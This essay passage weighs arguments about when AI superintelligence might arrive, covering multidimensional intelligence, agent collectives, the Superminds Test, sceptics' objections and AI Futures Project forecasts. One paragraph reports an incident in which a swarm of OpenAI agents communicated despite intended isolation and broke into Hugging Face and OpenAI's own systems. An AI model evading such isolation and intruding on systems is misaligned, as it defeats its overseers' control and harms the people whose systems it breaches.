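The common factor can't be used to predict when AI will overtake humans at everything, because it describes how AI models differ from each other and the data don't include people. A human lawyer who can draft a difficult contract can almost certainly also keep track of a case for six months, but an AI model that drafts equally well may lose the thread within days. Alexander acknowledges this unevenness, called spikiness in the field, but replies that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually overtake humans even at the things it does relatively badly. That is true, but it could take a long time,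 and a strong common factor is compatible with either fast or slow progress. If a system's weakest ability is 60 points behind the best humans on some test, it catches up in three years at 20 points a year and in twenty years at three points a year.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Taken literally, this means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. That makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something, which nobody has shown. The essay makes the same complaint about forecasts that place successive models at preschool, elementary-school and high-school level and extend the line. This is a good objection to claims about how fast intelligence is growing.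 It is a weaker objection to the claim that machines will overtake people, which only requires ranking intelligence, much as people could tell that one day was hotter than another before they had thermometers.

Alexander makes a related point, that a vague word can be hard to apply in close cases and still be easy to apply in extreme ones. The example is a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, by Garfinkel and colleagues, which gives a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is not one quantity, since some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, and a snake can be many feet long but only inches high. But a cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person.

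The ship is a clear case because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger no matter how much each dimension counts. Likewise, a machine that surpassed people at every cognitive task would be more intelligent, and no one would have to decide whether chemistry matters more than poetry, or whether either belongs to some general intelligence. Superintelligence therefore remains a usable concept even if Pinker is right that intelligence has many parts. Today's systems are not clear cases, because they surpass most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The parody gives no reason to think that a clear case will come, because it relies on readers already knowing that machines larger than people exist.

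### Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas on a society of minds

Evans and colleagues think the traditional picture of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They also say that intelligence has many dimensions and is not a single quantity that must be above or below the human scale. The "human scale" is itself unclear, they say, because human intelligence belongs more to groups than to individuals. The three authors work in the same Google research team, and Bratton is the philosopher who wrote about planetary sapience.

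Part of their evidence is historical. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that outlast their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

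The later steps support their view well, since people today have much the same brains as the Sumerians did and can do vastly more. The primate example is weaker because the theory they cite for it, Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, links larger groups to larger brains, so in that case individual brains improved too. The scribe example is also hard to reconcile with their premise. If an accounting system can be more intelligent than a person, then intelligence can be greater or less, at least in clear cases, and Alexander's argument depends on little more than that.

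The rest of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Evans and Agüera y Arcas took part in a study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which found that the chains often read like a conversation in which one voice proposes an answer, another questions it, and a third checks the working. They call this a "society of thought". When the researchers prompted the models to do this more, accuracy on hard problems rose. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way. In related experiments, developers rewarded a model only for correct answers, and it began to produce more of this conversation.

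Evans and colleagues say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. Raising the amount of debate and seeing accuracy go up is good evidence that debate helps. To show that it accounts for the whole advantage, researchers would also have to suppress the debate and see the advantage disappear.

Even if the finding holds completely, it doesn't clearly favour a society over a single mind. All the voices come from one network, which one company trains and runs. If a single system can produce its own panel of critics, a single superintelligent mind, which Evans and colleagues think will not arrive, could also have the benefits of social reasoning.

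Evans and colleagues expect much of the future to belong to "centaurs", mixed teams in which one person might direct many AI agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Agents can already copy themselves, hand parts of a problem to the copies and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine this happening at every level, with any copy that gets stuck setting up a small society of its own and dissolving it once the problem is solved. They conclude that the intelligence explosion is "already here".

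That conclusion is hard to test because Evans and colleagues don't say how much more capable a society of people and agents has to become before the increase counts as an explosion, and people have long worked in teams with machines. A useful test would be whether a group containing many agents can do things that its best member could not.

### How a collective could become superintelligent

In their DeepMind study, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger AGI systems, new kinds of AI, AI systems that improve AI, and collectives of AI agents. Several could happen at once. The collective route fits their definition of superintelligence closely, since a big enough collective might meet it even if none of its agents was much better than a good expert.

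Falling costs would make it possible to run enough AI systems to form such a group. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then round down. Ten more years at that rate would allow ten billion copies of an AI system for every one that can run today, more than the number of people alive. Investment may not keep growing so fast, but even without that growth they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. A budget that paid for ten copies of an expert-level agent would then pay for about 41,000 copies six years later. They warn that the savings could be smaller in practice, because more advanced systems might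 need much more computing power.

Having 41,000 copies of a model is useful only if together they can do more than one copy can. Suppose each copy answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three copies is right about 78% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies is almost always right. But copies of one model learned from the same data and tend to repeat its errors. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time however many copies take part. Giving the copies different roles and information, or mixing different models, might help, which is roughly what Evans and colleagues have in mind when they treat disagreement as a resource. They point out that AI developers have used almost none of the past century's research on how the size and structure of human teams affect performance.

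### The Superminds Test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence in a large society of agents that already existed. They define it with an inequality:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is a task, $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ produces working alone, $g$ is what the whole group produces, and $\mathcal{I}$ is how the agents interact. The group has to beat its best member, not just its average member.

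Read literally, this standard is very demanding because it applies to each task separately. Suppose one agent can answer every chemistry question but no legal ones, and another can answer every legal question but no chemistry ones. On an exam split evenly between the two subjects, each alone would get half marks, but together they would get full marks by passing each question to the right partner. On any single question, though, the pair only equals its better member, so the inequality fails. Division of labour, which accounts for much of what human organisations achieve, counts only if the exam is scored as a whole.

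The society was Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. Li and colleagues added their own "probing agents", which looked like ordinary participants but posted tasks with known answers and then stayed out of the discussion. The tasks came in three tiers, each testing something that the tier above depends on.

| Tier | What the agents had to do | What happened |
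|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Discuss very hard problems, such as questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam | The group did far worse than leading models working alone, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant |
| Information synthesis | Combine facts that several agents had posted | Most posts got no response, but agents that did respond often combined the facts correctly |
| Basic interaction | Take part in simple exchanges, such as counting in sequence | Most posts got no reply, and many replies ignored what came before |

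The agents on Moltbook were often capable enough, but they hardly engaged with one another, and their conversations rarely went beyond a single reply. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence.

This is a serious problem for Evans and colleagues, who had named Moltbook as an early glimpse of a society of interacting minds. It is evidence against the idea that such a society forms by itself once enough agents share a website. It is much weaker evidence about organised collectives, because Li and colleagues deliberately exclude groups with a predefined hierarchy or protocol. That rules out the machine equivalents of most of the institutions that Evans and colleagues admire, such as courts and bureaucracies. Moltbook's agents also had no shared goal and no reason to help a stranger with an exam question, and a human social network might not do well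 on the same test. The comparison in the top tier was with leading models, which may be stronger than the models behind many of Moltbook's agents. If so, the group did worse than a stronger outside model, which doesn't show that it did worse than its own best member.

Agents can coordinate without a designer when they have a reason to. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents found ways to communicate, though the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Together they broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had not foreseen that they could coordinate in this way, and it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. The incident doesn't by itself meet the definition in the Superminds Test, since a single agent with the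 same resources might have managed the break-in. But it suggests that the silence on Moltbook had more to do with the setting than with a general inability of agents to work together.

### What the premise implies for forecasts

The idea that intelligence has many parts can justify either a later or an earlier forecast for superintelligence. If superintelligence means surpassing people at essentially everything, the date depends on the ability that improves most slowly, and extrapolating from an average score gives a year that is too early. If it means outperforming a large human organisation, a collective of expert-level machines might get there before any single machine is far above human level, in which case a forecast based on one outstanding mind would be too late. Which error is larger depends on how quickly the weakest abilities are improving and how well many agents can work together,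 both of which researchers can measure.

This view is no reason to dismiss superintelligence. To dismiss it, Pinker would also have to show that some essential ability will stay out of machines' reach, and neither the variety of abilities nor the need for experiments shows that. Evans and colleagues don't dismiss the prospect of far more powerful intelligence, but they go too far when they warn that worrying about a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. The Future of Life Institute's petition calls for a ban on superintelligence that would depend on what a system can do, so it could cover a data centre full of cooperating agents even if nobody thought of them as one mind.

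## The view that superintelligence is decades away

Few of the people known for this view name a date decades away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the philosopher Toby Ord expect slower progress than AI companies do. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who runs the start-up AMI Labs, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, say that today's main method will never be enough by itself. One could accept this and still expect another kind of machine to succeed soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself explosively.

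Together they give four arguments that superintelligence is decades away: current systems lack essential abilities, society adopts technology slowly, computing power can't keep growing at its current pace, and research gets harder as it advances.

### Missing abilities

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that nobody had built a robot that can do a task without training for it, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He added that nobody had built a level-5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. LeCun grants that this works very well for programming and mathematics. But "language is easy", he said in January, according to Fortune (2026), and he thinks the physical world is much harder to predict.

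LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. A robot with a good world model could predict that pulling a plate from the bottom of a stack will bring down the rest, and choose another plan without breaking anything. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS".

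In November LeCun supported this with arithmetic, which IT之家 reported. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

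The two totals are similar, but they don't measure how much there was to learn. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what they saw a second earlier. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else. The conclusion is also only about text, while leading models already learn from images and from practice at tasks as well.

LeCun hasn't softened his view. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that a superintelligence that couldn't drive would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Soon after the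 announcement, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified. A few days later, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) treated it as established and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Even if the proof holds, it is a success in mathematics, where LeCun already concedes that language models do well. But driving is a poor test of superintelligence. The usual definitions concern cognitive work, and Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows an exception or two. LeCun's evidence would matter more if the lack of a world model also held machines back at long desk jobs that require planning, but machines have been getting better at these. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* cites METR's finding that in early 2025 Anthropic's models could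 complete tasks that took engineers a little under an hour. By mid-2026 they could complete tasks that would take more than a working day.

Marcus's main concern is reliability. He has argued for over twenty years that neural networks, the technology behind language models, need explicit rules to support them. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) explains that a network computes what is plausible, not what is true, so its output is sometimes made up. Small error rates become serious on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, it finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. If ordinary software around the model catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, the figure rises to about 90%.

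In an interview published on 7 November 2026, Marcus said that companies had been adding such software since late 2023 without admitting it. Engineers call it a harness. It runs the tools that the model calls and manages the model's memory and permissions. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of the harness for its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code was more than 500,000 lines long. Marcus regards these systems as the hybrids of networks and rules that he proposed in 2022.

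He was arguably right about the design, but this gives little reason to expect a long wait. Even if hybrids were the missing ingredient, the largest AI companies are already building them.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good AI agents would take a decade. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that he meant something like an employee or intern you could hire. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought AGI was at least a decade away. One gap he described was continual learning. If you tell a new human assistant once that a client hates phone calls, the assistant will remember it next month. A language model's own knowledge stays the same until developers retrain it, so it needs a written note that it has to find and use every time.

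Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, considers this a basic flaw. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argued that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its picture of the world. He thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. But he says engineers can fix "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Like LeCun, he is pessimistic about the method but not necessarily about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

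Some of these claims have aged much better than others.

| Claim | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | Overtaken, if it meant that progress would stop; still open, if it meant that networks need rules around them |
| Agents' work is "slop" (Karpathy, 2025) | Overtaken in programming, by his own account |
| Models don't keep learning on the job | Stands |
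| Models still make elementary mistakes | Stands, though harnesses catch some of them |
| No level-5 cars or robots that do unfamiliar chores | Stands |

Karpathy changed his mind about programming within months. Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, quotes him as saying in October 2025 that he relied mainly on autocomplete, and in December that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. He did not revise his estimate of a decade for AGI in these statements. But he based that estimate in large part on the weakness of agents, and agents have since become much better at programming.

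The remaining gaps are real, but people who agree about them can still expect very different dates. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems, much as a sceptic would. Yet by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), though ten months earlier he had said it could be five to ten years away. Some caution about his dates is warranted because he runs an AI laboratory and admits that he used some urgent language to get governments' attention.

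### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". They distinguish stages that people often treat as one. According to Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers first develop methods, such as language models. Companies turn these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people then start using the products, and eventually society adapts to them. Economists call this spread into use "diffusion".

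Different things limit the speed of each stage. Suppose researchers have a model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist, and can improve it in a few weeks by training it on more scans. A company that wants to sell it has to connect it to hospital records, find out how it fails on unusual patients and satisfy a regulator, which may take years. The hospital then has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumour and what its radiologists will do instead. Better training methods do little to speed up the regulator or the hospital. Narayanan also warns that tests of a model don't measure whether products built on it are useful.

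Karpathy's estimates of AI use in October 2026, reported in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, fit this picture well. He thought that around six billion people had barely used language models, one to two billion used free tools for simple tasks, and only about 20 million used the best models professionally in fields such as programming and mathematics. He wrote that most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift".

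But the same estimates suggest that superintelligence could arrive before AI is widely adopted. Karpathy estimated that only about 5,000 people had access to agents that could do years of expert work in weeks. If those people include the ones who build AI, development can speed up without wider adoption. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without finding a customer or getting a regulator's approval.

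Narayanan and Kapoor aren't trying to predict when superintelligence will arrive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

The need for human review could slow AI down, because people can check only so much. Karpathy worries that thousands of agents working together produce more than anyone can review. His example is 722 mathematical manuscripts that may occupy mathematicians for a while. If companies wait for people to understand each result before building on it, human reading speed will limit progress. Otherwise, companies will have less of the control that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Lean proofs avoid part of this problem because a computer checks the steps, but most work has no such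 check.

### Computing power, money and experiments

Slow diffusion could also delay superintelligence by leaving AI companies with less money. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that companies can't keep increasing their training compute at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Otherwise training compute would grow three to four times more slowly, and matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. The essay also predicts that the supply of natural text will run out around 2029.

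Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see how one generation of AI sells before they pay for the next. If a data centre takes three years to build instead of one, they have to wait about three times as long to make that judgement, however good the technology is.

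A slowdown in AI progress is the most direct way superintelligence could turn out to be decades away, but only if AI doesn't reach some crucial level first. Anyone who expects a slowdown should therefore pay special attention to the years before it. For example, if the chance of superintelligence is 8% a year for the next three years and 2% a year after that, the median arrival time is about 25 years away, but there is a 22% chance of arrival within three years.

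Ord's argument concerns how little each increase in computing power buys. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If $C$ is the amount of compute, this means

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\log 2}{\log 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

so ten times the compute reduces the error by only about 11%. Ord says developers have already achieved one such halving. Another would take a million times more compute again, and at the one after that he thinks it is "probably" over.

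Companies have partly turned to other methods, such as rewarding models for correct answers and letting them reason for longer. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord objects that longer reasoning sharply raises costs, and that training by reward works mainly where somebody can verify the answers. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so rapid progress during 2026 doesn't refute his forecast. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's measurements kept rising, since a test that ignores cost may not detect the problem.

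*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that progress would continue even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms and hardware alone would multiply effective compute by about 4.2 each year, close to the rate Genewein and colleagues expect. A millionfold increase would then take about ten years instead of six at the current rate, so the slowdown would not add decades. A small reduction in error can also accompany a large gain in ability. The halving of error that Ord describes roughly covers the period in which models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing working software.

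The weak point in this reply is its assumption that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate when spending levels off. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments probably drove much of the recent acceleration in AI development at Anthropic. If so, a slowdown in compute would also slow progress on algorithms, and ten years would be too optimistic.

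Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's report on that acceleration, then grew less comfortable with his position. The AI Futures Project had used the report to forecast AI systems that are superhuman at AI research in 2027, and perhaps systems that match top experts at virtually all cognitive work by the end of that year. Tadepalli objects that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually say that going from automated AI research to matching experts at other cognitive work requires data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli finds something like this plausible, though he says he hasn't studied it closely.

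Such data might be slow to arrive. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, so a model can practise thousands of times a day, but a company may need two years to find out whether it hired the right head of sales, and its directors may still disagree afterwards. However, ten thousand companies could produce ten thousand such results in the same two years, and human managers learn from far fewer. That suggests a delay of years rather than decades, provided that companies adopt AI and share their results. If they don't, slow diffusion would delay superintelligence itself as well as its effects.

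### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people, which he says rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". In most fields the easy discoveries come first, which would work against Good's intelligence explosion. A reader's *Summary* of the paper lists five reasons for doubt, including rapidly diminishing returns on spending in drug and agricultural research. Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that we should consider it unlikely until someone provides it.

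The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument gives Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one example. According to the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, doubling that number every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

But this example is less helpful to Thorstad than it looks. Let $A$ be the density of transistors and $R$ the amount of research effort, and suppose that

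$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{kR}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth was steady, so $R$ must have risen in step with $A^{\beta}$. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies density by about a million. Since effort rose about 18-fold, $\beta$ is about 0.21. Now imagine that chips had done the research themselves, and that research effort had risen in proportion to their density. The growth rate would then have been proportional to $A^{0.79}$, which rises as $A$ rises. Chip design would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

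In a field where 18 times the effort produced only one doubling, $\beta$ would be about 4.2, and growth would slow sharply even if machines did all the research. Drug and agricultural research may be closer to this case, and nobody knows for certain which of the two cases AI research resembles. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the long run of history this improvement has usually outweighed the increasing difficulty. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covers a November 2026 report that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that improvement is outweighing difficulty there for now.

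The calculation for chips is biased toward an intelligence explosion because it assumes that more machine effort can replace everything else that research needs. Some of the work may stay slow. If AI did four-fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only five times faster. This limit supports Thorstad's doubts about very sudden growth.

However, he is arguing only against a jump to many times human intelligence within months or a few years. AI could also become superintelligent gradually, with people still doing part of the research. His argument supports a wait of decades only if we also assume that progress without an intelligence explosion is slow, but transistor density rose about a millionfold in forty years without one.

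## The view that superintelligence is a few years away

People who expect superintelligence within a few years mostly rely on two trends. The resources that go into AI multiply every year, and AI systems have begun to do some of the research that improves AI. The growth in resources is easier to measure, but it isn't enough by itself to estimate when superintelligence will arrive. Estimating a date from AI's growing role in research is possible, but only with several further assumptions.

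### How fast the inputs grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down from 11.25. The hardware trend has lasted for six decades and the other two for about one decade. At the rounded rate, effective compute would reach a thousand times today's level in three years. Some measurements put the gain from algorithms nearer sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5, a much larger difference than the rounding. Effective compute would then grow about 256,000-fold in four years instead of 10,000-fold.

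None of these numbers measures ability. Researchers got the factor of three partly from how much less computation it now takes to match AlexNet, the best program for labelling photographs in 2012. That comparison measures how quickly the computation needed for old abilities falls, but doesn't show which new abilities a thousand times more effective compute would bring. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute, AI gains three steps in three years. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows a thousandfold in that time. They think either extreme, or anything in between, is possible.

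The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 suggests that increases of this size matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but nearly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science and law. But nobody worked out those abilities from the compute figures beforehand, and nobody can do so for future models.

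The arithmetic is more useful for estimating how many AI researchers a company could run. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5 times. The number of copies can therefore grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI now contributes 1% as much to research as people do, at these rates it would overtake them in about 17 months. If it contributes only 0.01%, that would take about 35 months. Since a hundredfold error in the starting point changes the date by only a year and a half, AI's small contribution today is weak evidence that it will take long to overtake people.

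However, the calculation assumes that running more copies of an AI system supplies whatever research lacks. If AI systems can't tell a promising idea from a dull one, running 25 times as many of them won't fix that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect growth to slow. They think the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as the power supply, and that algorithms might contribute a further factor of 1,000. Combined, that is a 10-million-fold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year.

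### From automated research to superintelligence

AI research mostly improves one of the three inputs, algorithms. If AI doubled the speed of that research, algorithms would gain two years' worth of efficiency in one. Their efficiency would grow 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold instead of 11-fold. Companies could use the resulting systems to speed up research again. Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on this loop, and the AI Futures Project has named two of its stages.

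A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is roughly a system so good that a company would choose a laboratory of only AIs over one staffed by the world's best researchers without AIs. This may be easier to achieve than it sounds. A company might prefer a million fast copies even if each had somewhat worse judgement than a good human researcher, and a company with an SAR might still want to keep its people.

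To reach an SAR, AI must take over the parts of research that people still do better, and the near-term forecasts assume that further training will achieve this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives that assumption some support. The company estimates that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI says humans are still central to the work.

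An SAR then has to speed up research a great deal. This assumes that laboratories mainly lack good researchers, not computing power for experiments. If a laboratory had a million researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments. The argument also assumes that research effort grows at least as fast as discoveries get harder, which Thorstad disputes.

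The next stage is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. An SAR can lead to TED-AI quickly only if its skill at AI research carries over to law, management and medicine, or if it finds ways to learn those fields without years of new data. Tadepalli's doubts apply here. An SAR could look for methods that learn from fewer examples, as people do, but nobody knows how long it would take to find them.

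The last step, to superintelligence, assumes only that progress doesn't stop at the level of the best human experts. This seems the safest of the assumptions, because the loop would still be running, with better researchers than before. By Morris and colleagues' definition, a TED-AI is already roughly a superintelligence. By the stricter DeepMind definition, many copies would also have to work together better than tens of thousands of experts do.

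If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of happening without a long delay, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all four do is about 41%. At 95% each it is 81%, and at 60% each it is 13%. So people who think every step is more likely than not can still disagree widely about how likely the conclusion is.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's new forecast. All the forecasters now think an SAR will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

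If "likely" means 75% and an SAR arrives by the end of 2027, these forecasts imply a 47% to 87% chance that TED-AI arrives by then too. The forecasters therefore give the second stage, which Tadepalli doubts, roughly even or better odds of taking only months.

Their biggest reason was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

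| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed that comes with each point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
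| Tom Davidson's model | Software that keeps improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use the same information about one company, and some of that information consists of employees' opinions about their own productivity. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

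Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained the labour-uplift method three months earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where they used it to predict when coding would be automated. An uplift of 1.5 means that a programmer with AI works 1.5 times as fast as one without it. The forecasters subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If the remainder starts at 0.5 and doubles every six months, the uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 9 after two years. They predict that coding will be automated when the uplift reaches the level they would expect from a system that could replace the programmers. They preferred this method to extending METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a programmer, or whether any finite length does. But the uplift method has a similar problem,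 since the forecasters have to choose what level of uplift corresponds to replacing programmers. They also acknowledge that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

The February 2027 date comes from the AI Futures model, which simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about how strongly research responds to automation. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Unlike the simpler methods, this method accounts for further speed-ups as automation continues.

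However, hardly any of the model's simulations had produced such a speed-up. In August even the most aggressive version of the model, which used the assumptions of the group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a chance of less than 4%. A result this unlikely under the model may mean that the model is wrong. Suppose we began 90% sure that the model was basically right, and thought that an observation like this had a 40% chance if it was missing something important. After the observation, we should be slightly more than 50% sure that it is missing something. We then have little reason to trust what the few simulations that happen to match METR's number predict will come next. Lifland and colleagues look for what went wrong, but they reach no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates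 moved later.

The straight-line estimate is easier to defend because it requires only that the recent pace continue. It may even be too cautious, since it ignores further speed-ups. But it is based on about a year of unusually fast progress, and it assumes that the abilities that have been improving are the ones still needed for an SAR.

### Research taste, the last human advantage

The forecasters think people's last important advantage will be "research taste", or judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Two researchers with the same computers and equal programming skill can differ greatly in how much they discover, because one wastes fewer experiments. If AI matched people at this too, a company would have little reason to keep human researchers involved.

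*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed program wrote the code, so a model couldn't score higher by programming better. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each task as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached that standard with less than half the computing for experiments (2.3 times as efficient, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

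This is the most direct evidence that taste isn't a permanent human advantage. The speed of improvement is much less clear. The leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, compared with every 14 months before that. But it shows no acceleration when measured by final scores, and is still doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be right, because if scores on a task rise steeply at first and then level off, a model that does only a little better overall may still reach the experts' score far sooner. But the two results suggest very different dates, and it isn't obvious which measure matters more to a laboratory.

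The test also assigned every model a problem, so it didn't measure the ability to choose interesting ones, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste. Each run lasted at most 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so the models didn't have to judge which small results would still hold in a very large training run.

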